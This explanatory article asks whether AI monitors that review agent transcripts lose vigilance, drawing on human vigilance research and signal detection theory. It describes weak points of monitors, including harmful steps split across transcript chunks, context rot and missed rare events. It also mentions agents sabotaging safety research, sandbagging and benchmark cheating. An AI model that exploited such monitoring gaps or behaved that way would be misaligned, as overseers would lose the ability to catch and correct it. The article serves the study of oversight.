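# Do AI Monitors Lose Vigilance? Human Vigilance Research and the Evidence on Machine Monitors

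## What a vigilance decrement is and what an AI monitor does

People who watch for rare events, such as a faint blip on a radar screen or a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss more of them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and they have measured it in the laboratory since Norman Mackworth's experiments of the 1940s. AI developers now use language models for a similar job, reading the record of what another AI system has done and flagging anything that looks harmful. They do this mainly because no human staff could read so much, but partly because they assume a machine does not tire. If that assumption is wrong, a monitor that did well in a short test before deployment could miss far more than its developer believes.

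These monitors are already the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, according to Jotautaitė (2026) in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, a post for the evaluation company Apollo Research. An agent is an AI model that works through a task by itself, running commands and using tools. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, reports in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that such agents now do safety research and help train new models. The companies worry that a misaligned model, one with aims its developer did not intend, could use this work to sabotage the research meant to show how dangerous it is. GovAI examines "offline" monitoring, in which the monitor reviews an action after the agent has carried it out. The monitor can flag the action to someone but cannot stop it, and if it misses an action, there may be nobody else checking.

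An incident in July 2026 shows how much text there can be to read. During a cybersecurity test, hundreds of OpenAI's agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three outside investigators then spent six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published by the evaluation nonprofit METR, counts about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and often many millions of tokens (word fragments) each. *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the text to roughly 10,000 typical novels, which is probably too low because it works out at only about a million tokens per transcript. The investigators handed most of the reading to AI agents, although METR rated the agents' judgment and reliability as significantly worse than those of human researchers.

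### What the monitor receives and what it returns

An AI monitor is a language model that reads the record of work by another AI system, the agent, and flags what looks harmful. In each call to the monitor, a program sends it one block of text and receives one reply. The block begins with instructions on what counts as harmful (such as sabotage, deception or weakening a security setting), which ordinary activity to leave alone, and how to answer. The rest is the transcript, which contains the agent's messages, tool calls and results in order. A tool call is a request by the agent to do something outside the conversation, such as running a command or editing a file.

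A model's context is all the text it processes in one call, and every model has a maximum context length. In March 2026 the programmer Simon Willison noted that a context of one million tokens had become generally available for two of Anthropic's models, at the standard price per token even for long prompts. OpenAI and Google still charged more for prompts above 272,000 and 200,000 tokens respectively. Developers can therefore give a monitor a day of an agent's work in one call, and with some models they pay no premium for it. A transcript of several million tokens still has to be split or summarised, and a harmful act whose steps fall into different pieces may look innocent in each.

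The simplest reply is a yes/no verdict. Other monitors return a numerical suspicion score, and the developer picks the value above which a transcript is flagged. *Paranoid Monitors*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, uses such scores and rates a monitor by its "suspicion gap", the mean score of the malicious transcripts minus the mean score of the benign ones. A gap near zero means that the scores, on average, do not separate the two. Unlike verdicts, scores let a tester change the cut-off afterwards and see what each setting would have caught. In a yes/no monitor, the cut-off is implicit in the wording of the instruction, so "flag anything unusual" sets a lower cut-off than "flag only clear violations".

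Transcripts that the monitor flags go through further filters, and human reviewers then judge whether the flagged activity is a real concern and decide what to do about it. GovAI points out that the filters can discard a transcript that the monitor flagged correctly. The process as a whole therefore can't catch a larger share of harmful transcripts than the monitor flags, and what it catches is sometimes well below that share.

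### Four ways in which time can enter

During a radar operator's watch, the amount seen, the number of judgements made and the time spent sitting there all increase together. For a machine, these can vary separately, so "time on watch" can mean any of four quantities.

It can mean the length of the transcript the monitor reads in one call. An agent that works for a day produces far more text than one that works for ten minutes, and a single harmful command is then surrounded by thousands of harmless ones. Little clock time needs to pass, because the model processes all the text in that one call.

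It can also mean the number of items that a model judges in one shared context. Developers sometimes put many items into a single call and ask for a verdict on each, so that they pay for the instructions only once. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Judged in Company*, explain how this changes the model's input. A model that judges 25 items in one call has all 25 texts in its context from the start, and by the twelfth verdict the context also includes its first eleven. Xie and Alanwar call a grader "separable" if its verdict on an item depends neither on the other items nor on the item's place among them, and they note that nothing in the usual design of a language model enforces this. Similarly, a monitor that follows an agent through one continuing conversation and gives a verdict after each step also reads its own earlier verdicts.

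A monitor may judge ten thousand transcripts, each in a separate call. An ordinary language model keeps nothing between calls. Its parameters, the numbers set during training, don't change, and each new context starts empty. Two calls on the same transcript can still give different answers because of random sampling or small numerical differences in the computation, but nothing makes those differences trend in one direction as the number of calls grows. The exception is a monitor with a memory, such as notes on past cases that a program pastes into every new instruction, because earlier work then reaches later calls as text in the context.

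Finally, time can mean months in service. Over those months, the monitored agents take on new kinds of task, newer agents replace them, or a provider swaps the model the monitor runs on. Drift is a change in what a monitor reads, or in the model it runs on, after its developer has tested it. Even if the monitor's parameters stay the same, the test results may no longer describe the work it does.

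Real deployments mix repetition with length. If a monitor rereads the whole transcript after every action the agent takes, its hundredth call is also one of its longest, so a fall in detection at that point could come entirely from length. Testing the effect of either one requires holding the other constant.

### Lost sensitivity or a stricter threshold

Detections can fall over time, however time is defined, for two different reasons. The observer may have become worse at telling harmful from harmless, or may tell them apart as well as ever but need more evidence to raise an alarm. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research on people, lists both as possible sources of the human decrement. It also argues that too many studies rely on detection rates and reaction times, which cannot distinguish between the two.

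Signal detection theory, which psychologists took up in the decades after the Second World War, uses two measurements. The detection rate, H, is the share of harmful items that the observer flags; the rest are misses. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless items that the observer flags. In the theory, every item produces some amount of evidence of harm in the observer. These amounts scatter in a bell curve around a low value for harmless items and around a higher value for harmful ones. The observer flags an item whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

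Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field's first 75 years, gives the unit: the standard deviation of the curves, the usual measure of their width. The threshold, c, which psychologists call the criterion, is the point at which alarms begin, counted from the midpoint between the two centres. Both follow from H and F:

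d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 90% gives 1.282 and 2% gives −2.054. A positive c means the observer is cautious and lets some harmful items pass to avoid false alarms. Many papers on vigilance report the threshold as β instead, where ln β = c × d′.

Take a monitor that at first flags 90% of harmful transcripts and 2% of harmless ones. Its d′ is 1.282 + 2.054, or about 3.34. Later its detection rate is down to 60%. What has happened depends on the false alarms:

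| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 90% | 2% | 3.34 | 0.39 |
| Later, false alarms unchanged | 60% | 2% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Later, false alarms down | 60% | 0.1% | 3.34 | 1.42 |

If the false alarm rate is still 2%, d′ has dropped to 2.31 and the monitor has lost sensitivity. (c also rises, even though the monitor flags harmless transcripts as often as before, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and that midpoint shifts as they move closer together.) If the false alarm rate has fallen to 0.1%, d′ is unchanged, so the monitor still separates harmful from harmless transcripts as well as it did on the first day, and only its threshold has moved.

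How a developer can repair the monitor depends on whether its threshold has moved or its sensitivity has fallen. Suppose it reads 100,000 transcripts a day and ten are harmful, so the base rate (the share that are harmful) is one in 10,000. At the start, the monitor catches nine of the ten and raises about 2,000 false alarms. If only the threshold has moved, it catches six and raises about 100, and the developer can restore the original figures by lowering the threshold or rewording the instruction. If sensitivity has fallen to 2.31, no threshold will restore them. Catching nine of the ten again would mean flagging about 15% of the harmless transcripts, or about 15,000 a day, which people would have to review.

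Real monitors face this trade-off even when their performance has not declined. In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) had several models check agent transcripts that human reviewers had already labelled. At a 5% false alarm rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the cheating on benchmark tasks and around 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its abilities. By the formula above, the sandbagging figure corresponds to a d′ of about 2.5. Hall and Thompson found that they had to sift through more false alarms as they tried harder to catch every case. They concluded that the models they tested were useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that relying on them did not look feasible when it is very important to catch nearly every instance.

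The formulas assume that both bell curves are normal and equally wide. A language model's scores may not meet that assumption, so d′ is safer for comparing one monitor under two conditions than as an absolute grade. Rare false alarms cause a second problem. *Beyond detection rate*, a paper on human vigilance, explains that when observers raise almost no false alarms at the start of a watch, the rate has no room to fall, and a stricter threshold then looks the same as lost sensitivity. Testing a monitor on a small sample creates the same problem. With 50 harmless transcripts, a monitor whose true false-alarm rate is 2% has a better than one in three chance of raising no false alarms, so a clean result could belong to either of the later rows in the table. With 3,000 harmless transcripts, the expected counts for those rows are 60 and 3, which are easy to tell apart.

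There are three main views on whether AI monitors suffer anything like the human decrement. The first is that monitors do not tire, because each separate call starts from the same parameters and an empty context, so nothing like fatigue can build up. The second is that they lose vigilance in their own way, mainly through context rot, the fall in accuracy as the context grows, which Chroma's *Context Rot* reported across 18 models. The third is that the comparison with fatigue is misleading. On this view, monitors often miss things because they lack information or a procedure for checking, as *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found with nine models, and a monitor can lack both from its first transcript.

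## What research on human observers found

All three views use the human vigilance decrement as their point of comparison. Psychologists have repeatedly produced it in the laboratory but still disagree about its cause. However, a study of 360 specialists doing a real monitoring job did not find a decrement.

### Mackworth's clock test

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar observers were missing German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a book from the US National Academies, the observers were well trained and clearly motivated, yet they missed more submarines the longer they were on watch. Mackworth studied the problem in the laboratory and published his results in 1948. Shalev describes the test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface like the hand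 of a clock, advancing by the same distance every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the observer had to report the skip. There were 12 skips in 20 minutes, or about one in every 100 steps, which made 72 in a two-hour watch.

Detection fell by about 10% after the first half hour and more gradually for the rest of the two hours. Many later experiments found a similar curve. The National Academies chapter reports that the decline is typically complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15. But these curves are group averages, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that individual observers rarely follow them closely.

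Mackworth also tested observers who rested for 30 minutes after their first half hour, and they recovered fully. Another group watched the clock for two hours while waiting for a telephone message. They missed more skips overall, but did sharply better when a message came after an hour, encouraging them to try harder. Mackworth gave a third group a second display showing an aircraft and told them to expect more signals when it entered a "danger zone", but this made no difference. The telephone result is hard to interpret because the message both interrupted the watch and encouraged the observer. *The vigilance decrement* attributes the improvement to the interruption, and reports that urging people to be attentive had no effect.

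### Which tasks lose sensitivity

Early researchers mostly counted detections. Psychologists began to separate sensitivity (d′) from the threshold in 1963 and got conflicting results. Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that their observers' threshold rose during the watch while d′ held steady. Jane Mackworth and M. M. Taylor, whose observers looked for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, found that d′ fell.

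In 1979 Raja Parasuraman proposed that the answer depends on two features of the task. One is the event rate, the number of items (signals and non-signals together) the observer has to judge per minute. The other is memory load. In a "simultaneous" task, each item contains everything the observer needs to judge it, while in a "successive" task the observer has to compare each item with a remembered standard. Parasuraman reviewed the published studies and found that d′ had fallen only in successive tasks with a high event rate, and not in all of those.

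*The vigilance decrement* describes how he then tested the idea with sounds. In the simultaneous task, people heard short bursts of noise and had to report any that contained a tone. In the successive task, every sound was a tone, and they had to report any that was slightly louder than usual. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Targets came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice at the fast rate, so about one sound in 15 was a target at both rates. Over three 15-minute blocks, both detections and false alarms fell in all four conditions, almost certainly because people became more cautious. Sensitivity fell only in the successive task at the fast rate.

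This left open whether sensitivity had not declined in the simultaneous task because the task didn't require memory or because it required finding a signal in noise. Parasuraman's second experiment therefore used pairs of flashing lights. Some observers had to notice when both lights were slightly dimmer than usual, which required them to remember the usual brightness. Others had to notice when one light was dimmer than the other, or when a small circle appeared in one of them. Detections fell in all three tasks, but d′ fell only in the one that relied on memory.

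Later work found that the conditions Parasuraman identified do make a loss of sensitivity more likely, but that losses also occur outside them. Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies published between 1980 and 1992. For each condition, they divided the fall in sensitivity from the first period of the watch to the last by a measure of the random variation in the scores. The average was 0.73 and the median 0.55, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of conditions. The effect of event rate depended on the type of task. In successive tasks with physical signals such as brightness or loudness, the predicted loss rose from near zero at the slowest rates to 1.0 at the fastest. In simultaneous tasks with letters or digits, it rose to 0.5. In the other two combinations, faster rates slightly reduced the predicted loss.

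### Why the decrement happens

One explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up a limited supply of mental resources, which only rest can restore. If so, harder tasks should produce faster declines. Harry Jerison found this in 1963 when he asked people to watch three displays at once. Their performance began to fall from the first signal, instead of after five or ten minutes. But Jack Adams and colleagues gave people between 6 and 36 sources to watch for several hours and found little or no decline, although the observers missed signals throughout. Resource theorists therefore need to explain why some very demanding tasks don't exhaust people.

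Other psychologists argue that vigilance declines because people have too little to do. Monotony, in their view, leads people to perform the task mindlessly or think about something else. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one experiment in which people did worse on an undemanding task than when they also had a second task, and another in which people reported more off-task thoughts as the watch went on. Mackworth's telephone group is a counterexample, because waiting for a message gave them more to do and they performed worse overall. Jumping spiders also get worse at detection over time, and daydreaming seems an unlikely explanation for them. In an experiment by Melrose and colleagues (2019), the spiders' detection rate fell from about 57% to 40% over roughly 12 minutes, while people's fell from about 80% to 70%.

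A third account, the opportunity-cost model, explains the decline in vigilance by motivation rather than by attention running out. On this account, using attention on one task means giving up others, so people shift it elsewhere as the watch becomes less worthwhile than the alternatives. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues, in *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement*, tested this with a ten-minute task in which scenes faded into one another about every 0.8 seconds. The 36 participants pressed a key for city scenes, 90% of the total, and had to hold back for mountains. Each person started with $18 and did the task in two versions. In one, every wrong press at a mountain cost 25 cents, so the amount still at stake shrank as the task went on. In the other, they would lose all $18 if they pressed at one specially marked mountain, which could supposedly appear at any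 time but always came after the ten minutes the researchers analysed.

If resources run out, performance should decline in both versions. If people are weighing costs and benefits, keeping the full $18 at stake should reduce the decline. Esterman and colleagues found a typical decline with the small losses and a smaller one with the large loss, which favours the opportunity-cost model. But the reduction was clearest among people who did the large-loss version second, so experience with the task may also have been necessary. Esterman and colleagues also cite an experiment in which Hopstaken and colleagues let people's performance decline for two hours and then offered a reward. Performance recovered, and so did the widening of the pupils in response to each item, which is a sign of arousal. If people had exhausted a resource, they should have needed rest to recover.

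Mixed accounts combine these ideas. David Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people's supply of resources stays constant, but the mind wanders by default and people gradually lose the control needed to keep those resources on the task. Others think that both too much and too little demand cause a decrement, so performance should decline least at intermediate demand. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites one experiment in which performance declined markedly under low and high load but not under intermediate load. It adds that researchers have not always been able to replicate this result. Most specialists no longer expect one explanation to cover every case, and *The vigilance decrement* concludes that several causes often operate at once.

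### Whether sensitivity really falls

Some psychologists doubt that observers lose sensitivity at all. In 2016 Thomson, Derek Besner and Daniel Smilek argued that many modern vigilance tasks are so easy that people raise almost no false alarms, which makes a growing reluctance to report signals look like lost sensitivity.

To test this, the researchers showed people a series of words and asked them to report any four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects. A second group also saw lures, which were creatures without four legs, as often as targets. The lures caused enough false alarms that a drop in the false-alarm rate could be measured. When the researchers calculated sensitivity from all the words, it appeared to decline in both groups. When they compared targets only with lures, the decline disappeared and only the threshold for reporting a target had changed.

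Critics replied that Thomson and colleagues had overlooked large parts of the literature, including experiments with plenty of false alarms. But a large study by Luna and colleagues (2021) supports the same conclusion as the word experiment. Sensitivity appeared to fall among participants whose false-alarm rate started close to zero, but not among those whose rate started fairly high.

McCarley and Yamani (2021), in *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement*, tried to avoid the problem by varying the strength of the signal. A psychometric curve plots how often an observer reports a signal against how strong it is. If the observer becomes more cautious, the whole curve shifts towards stronger signals. If sensitivity falls, the curve becomes flatter because weak and strong signals are harder to tell apart. If attention lapses more often, the observer misses more of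 even the strongest signals, and the top of the curve drops. They compared 99 young adults' performance in the first and last blocks of a visual task and found evidence of all three changes.

This did not settle the dispute. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to Luna's data in 2022, they found evidence for lapses where the earlier analysis had suggested a loss of sensitivity. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites two follow-up studies that used psychometric curves, and both found that only the stricter threshold and the lapses were robust. The evidence that people become more cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that they become worse at telling signals from noise.

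Lapses are easy to mistake for a loss of sensitivity or a shift in threshold. An observer who flags 90% of signals and 10% of non-signals has a d′ of 2.56 and a threshold of 0. If they stop looking for a fifth of the watch and flag nothing in that time, but judge as well as before for the rest, they flag 72% of signals and 8% of non-signals overall. The standard formulas then give a d′ of 1.99 and a threshold of 0.41, so the observer seems less sensitive and more cautious, even though their judgment was unchanged whenever they were looking. Asking them to flag more of the doubtful cases wouldn't help with the items they never looked at, but checking those items again could.

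### How rare targets raise the miss rate

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, regardless of how long they have been working. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner demonstrated this prevalence effect in 2005 by asking people to search cluttered images for tools. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did, even though the tools were just as visible.

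Rarity may also explain much of the change in threshold during a watch. In 1978 the psychologist Angus Craig suggested that people begin by expecting too many signals, because instructions and practice sessions tend to contain a lot of them. As they learn how rare signals really are, they report fewer, so detections and false alarms both fall. Craig reanalysed 30 published studies and found strong support for this. An experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun (1969) is also consistent with it. Observers saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger, which happened in between 2% and 36% of the rows. The threshold rose with time, more so when targets were rarer, and d′ didn't change. An observer who behaves as Craig describes is adjusting to what they have seen, and need not be tired or bored. The adjustment is sensible if a missed signal does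 no more harm than a false alarm, but dangerous if it does far more.

Adding more observers does not necessarily help, because rarity makes all of them more likely to miss targets. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of them on average, and majority votes did slightly worse than individuals. If each person recognises a cancerous cell with probability p, and they judge independently, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), which is higher than p only if p is above one half. Here p was 0.489, so the formula gives 0.484.

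Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for prizes by labelling medical images. Users received feedback on a third of the images, for which the answers were already known. The rest needed labels, and 20% of those showed cancerous cells. Among the feedback images, 20% were cancerous for some users and 50% for others. On the images that needed labels, users in the 20% group missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. In the 50% group, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two error rates much closer together. The images that needed labels did not differ between the groups, so the feedback alone had changed how people judged them. Because false alarms rose as misses fell, most of the improvement looks like a lower threshold for calling a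 cell cancerous rather than a better ability to tell cancerous cells from healthy ones.

The platform could also correct the answers afterwards. Some users gave a probability that each cell was cancerous instead of a yes or no, and their probabilities were systematically too low for cancerous cells. Epping and colleagues used the images with known answers to estimate and correct this error, first for each user and then for the pooled answers. With 20% feedback, the correction reduced a nine-person group's misses to about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. Groups giving yes/no answers missed 28%. The pooled probabilities therefore contained useful information about the rare cells that a majority vote did not use.

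### What happens outside the laboratory

The largest tests of vigilance in real work have been in breast screening. In England, two specialists read each woman's mammograms, usually working through a batch in the same order. If both become less vigilant towards the end, they will tend to miss cancers in the same women. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (*Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, 2016) ran a randomized trial of whether reversing the order for one reader would help. Each reader would then be fresh for a different part of the batch, and one might catch what the other had missed.

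The trial covered 1,194,147 women at 46 screening centres. The pairs detected cancer in 0.88% of women when they read in opposite orders and 0.87% when they read in the same order, a difference well within chance. Pairs who read in opposite orders also didn't disagree with each other more often, as would be expected if their vigilance peaked on different women. The trial was large enough to make this informative, because the 95% confidence interval extends only to about one extra cancer per 2,500 women, and the researchers had hoped for one per 2,000.

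This suggests that any decrement within a batch was too small for reading order to matter, but it doesn't show that readers never lose vigilance. The median batch covered only 35 women, which takes less than an hour to read at a typical pace. In 30 of the 46 centres, the software also let the second reader see the first reader's decision, which could have hidden some differences between the two readers. NIHR's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, a summary from the British public body that funded the trial, limits the conclusion to screening programmes in which two people read each case.

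A later analysis of the same data looked at longer sessions. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and Vigilance in Medical Experts Detecting Breast Cancer*, followed the 360 readers through as many as 200 women's mammograms without a break of 20 minutes or more, which is about two hours' work for most of them. The share of cancers they detected did not change significantly. They did recall fewer women for further tests, and they worked faster:

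| Position since last break | Women recalled | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

As the readers went on, they recalled fewer women but found about as many cancers, so nearly all of the drop was in false alarms. Recalls fell for both readers even when the two worked in opposite orders, so the drop was not due to easier cases coming later.

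The researchers explain this with a model developed for the prevalence effect. In the model, a searcher has one threshold for deciding that something is a target and another for giving up the search. Over a session, readers demand more evidence before recalling a woman and stop searching sooner, but their underlying ability stays the same. A stricter threshold would normally reduce the number of cancers detected. The reduction may have been very small here because the readers began by recalling so many women that the ones they later stopped recalling had only minimal signs of cancer.

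That will not be true everywhere. An observational study of 610,104 women in Norway found that false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases in a batch, while the number of cancers detected fell by 5%. The study did not include cancers that the readers missed, and it did not rule out that harder cases came at different points in the batch. Still, the two studies suggest that experts grow more cautious about flagging cases as they work, and that how many more targets they miss as a result depends on their starting threshold.

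Mammogram reading also differs from Mackworth's test in ways that probably protect the reader. The image stays on the screen, whereas a skipped step is gone in a second. Readers set their own pace, choose their own breaks, and know that a missed cancer could kill someone. The psychologist Peter Hancock goes further and argues that experimenters create the decrement by forcing people to keep watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* rejects this as a general explanation, citing studies of automated driving and military surveillance in which detection declined under realistic conditions. Among airport baggage screeners, the decrement seems to depend on pace. A study of 22 screeners at an international airport found little sign of a decrement at low or medium image rates, but one developed at a high rate.

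### What helps human observers

Breaks have the longest record of support. Mackworth's observers recovered fully after half an hour's rest, and in a 1958 experiment by Herbert Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Some laboratory studies have found no benefit, but regulators have still set rules for breaks, every 20 to 30 minutes for airport screeners in the European Union and every 10 to 15 minutes for people reading cervical smears in England. The field evidence for such short limits is weak. The airport study found no difference in the number of threats detected between screeners who worked for the usual 20 minutes and screeners who could work for up to 60 and stop when they wanted. In breast screening, readers had a higher recall rate and raised more false alarms after breaks. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore recommend letting readers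 choose when to stop.

In rotation, a fresh person takes over the watch at fixed times. The practice follows from Mackworth's advice to limit demanding watches to 30 minutes. The evidence for it is mostly indirect: if people decline within half an hour and recover with rest, replacing them should work at least as well as resting them. But the airport comparison provides no evidence that 20-minute turns improve detection, and the reading-order trial found no gain from pairing readers who were at different points in their session. Rotation makes most sense for fast tasks with brief signals, where the decrement is largest.

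Feedback has better support. Mackworth could reduce or eliminate the decrement by telling observers how they were doing, and the DiagnosUs experiment showed that the mix of cases in the feedback affects real labelling work. According to the National Academies chapter, people who train with frequent signals do better later, even when signals have become rare. Rewards can also help, but *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes the improvement as a brief burst.

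Airports combine several of these remedies by planting targets. Software adds images of weapons or explosives to X-rays of real bags, and the screener has to find them. Since the airport knows where the planted threats are, it can measure how many each screener catches. Real threats are too rare for that. Planting also makes targets more common. If one bag in 10,000 contained a real threat and the software added a fake one to every hundredth bag, screeners would see about a hundred times as many targets. Given the research on prevalence, they would probably miss a smaller share of them.

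Planted targets are a good way to measure detection, but there is less direct evidence that they improve it. The airport study used them to compare work schedules, not to compare screening with and without them. A study that mixed simulated aircraft into live radar traffic found no decrement among 16 operators, but it doesn't show that the simulated aircraft prevented one. The DiagnosUs experiment, the closest to a direct test, suggests that extra targets reduce misses if people also get feedback, but also increase false alarms. Planted images may also be easier to find than real threats. In an undercover test of American airports, screeners missed more than 70% of the mock knives, guns and explosives that investigators carried through.

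## The case that AI monitors do not tire

Within a few years of Mackworth's experiments, psychologists were advising engineers to give monitoring to machines. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) considered how to divide American air traffic control between people and equipment. Their comparison of what each does better became known as the Fitts list. They credited people with sensitive eyes and ears, pattern recognition, improvisation, long-term memory, inductive reasoning and judgment. They considered machines faster, stronger, better at computation and short-term storage, and able to do many things at once. They also considered machines better at repetitive work, partly because machines do not "become bored and inattentive".

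One design under discussion at the time was automatic control with a person standing by to notice faults. Fitts and colleagues cited Mackworth's results against it and proposed the reverse, in which machines would monitor people and stop them from breaking basic safety rules, such as the rule against assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already divided the work in a similar way, with staff moving the traffic and equipment that was mainly automatic guarding against collisions. But Fitts and colleagues still treated the idea that people cannot efficiently monitor automatic equipment as a hypothesis, and they wanted researchers to test it in places such as power plants and military lookout posts.

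An AI monitor does not fit neatly on either side of their list. A fixed rule is enough to detect two aircraft in the same block of space, but deciding whether an agent's command is sabotage or a reasonable repair takes judgment. The list assigns judgment to people, with a warning that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. It therefore supports the case for AI monitors only through its point about repetitive work, which is a reason to expect a monitor to be steady but has no bearing on how good the monitor's judgment is.

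*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) applied the vigilance research to industrial plants and aircraft. Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The breast-screening results suggest that this is too strong as a rule for all monitoring, although mammogram readers judge a new case every minute or so. Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to watch for unlikely faults, and then asked who notices when the alarm itself stops working. The operator will not check it carefully if it has worked well for a long time. Making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

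Bainbridge suggested using "alarms on alarms" where necessary and designing automatic systems to fail obviously. An AI monitor that misses an act of sabotage does not fail obviously, because it returns the same reply as it does for a harmless transcript.

### The argument from separate calls

The case for AI monitors does not have to rest on a general belief about machines, because it is possible to list everything that can affect a verdict. A deployed model's weights (its parameters) stay fixed between calls, and each separate call starts with an empty context. Let pₙ(x) be the chance that the monitor flags a given input x, meaning the instruction and the transcript together, on its nth call. Then

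pₙ(x) = f(x, wₙ, sₙ, mₙ)

where w is the weights, s is the settings and the software and hardware that run the model, and m is anything carried over from earlier calls. If w and s stay the same and m is empty, nothing on the right-hand side depends on n. The chance of detection is then the same on the millionth call as on the first.

This conclusion holds whichever explanation of the human decrement is correct. Each explanation requires a change in the observer that carries over from one item to the next, whether that is a depleted resource, growing boredom or a better idea of how rare the signals are. No such change carries over between separate calls. Even the adjustment that Craig described, which involves no fatigue, requires an observer who remembers how few signals there have been so far.

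But these conditions are strict. A shared context or a memory means that m is no longer empty, and a model update changes w. A provider can also change s without touching the model. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) cites a study in which benchmark scores shifted by up to 16.6 points when only the software running the model changed. Such a change would appear as a jump on a particular date rather than a gradual decline. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that companies' monitoring set-ups change continuously alongside their internal deployments. The argument therefore applies to one version of a monitor, for as long as that version lasts.

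The argument also applies to only one input at a time. A monitor's detection rate is the average of p(x), its chance of catching transcript x, over the harmful transcripts it receives. If harder transcripts start to arrive, the rate falls even though the monitor is as likely as before to catch any particular one.

### What random variation does

Two calls on the same transcript can give different verdicts, partly by design. A language model computes a score z for every token it could produce next, and the program usually draws one at random. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives the standard formula for the probability of drawing token i:

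P(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The temperature, T, controls how randomly the model samples its output. Suppose a monitor answers in one word and, at T = 1, has a 90% chance of flagging a harmful transcript. Over a series of calls on that same transcript, it will miss about one time in ten, but a miss is no more likely late in the series than early.

Random variation can still look like a trend in a small sample. If a monitor's true detection rate is H and it reads N harmful transcripts drawn from the same mix, the measured rate has a standard deviation of √(H(1 − H)/N). With H = 90% and N = 100, the standard deviation is three percentage points, so a tester who measured 93% one month and 87% the next would have little reason to suspect a decline. With 10,000 transcripts, it is 0.3 points, and the same drop would be conclusive evidence of a decline.

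Setting the temperature to zero makes the program always choose the highest-scoring token, which removes the deliberate randomness but does not make the monitor more accurate. If a one-word monitor has a 40% chance of flagging a transcript at a temperature of 1, then at zero it will miss that transcript practically every time.

Some variation remains even at zero temperature. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers process requests from many users in batches, and that batch size can change how the calculation is done. A verdict can therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. Providers also store and reuse the computation for text that many calls share, such as a monitor's instructions. This can change an answer too, but it brings in no information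 about earlier transcripts because the server reuses only its work on identical text.

These effects are largest for borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured them on several models and types of processor, and found them negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A monitor that is nearly certain about a transcript should therefore give almost the same verdict every time.

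If heavy use of a server made answers worse, the scatter might follow a daily pattern. To look for one, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, gave the same physics problem to the same version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The task was not monitoring, but this is a good test of the argument because it involved 6,930 separate calls with identical input. The average score was 0.63 out of 1, with no significant trend over the three months. Given the scatter in the scores, a fall of more than about 0.03 would probably have been detectable. In a smaller check, *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average results on one fixed prompt were fairly stable over five days.

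Tschisgale and Wulff reported daily and weekly cycles that accounted for about 20% of the variance in averages of ten answers. They suggested server load as a cause but did not test it. The cycles may not be real. They tested almost 90 frequencies at a 5% threshold each, so about four should have passed by chance, and six passed. Also, single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of about 0.0068 even without cycles. The published figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069, which leaves very little for cycles to explain. Even if the cycles are real, a monitor would perform better at some times and worse at others, without a lasting decline.

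### People and a monitor on the same task

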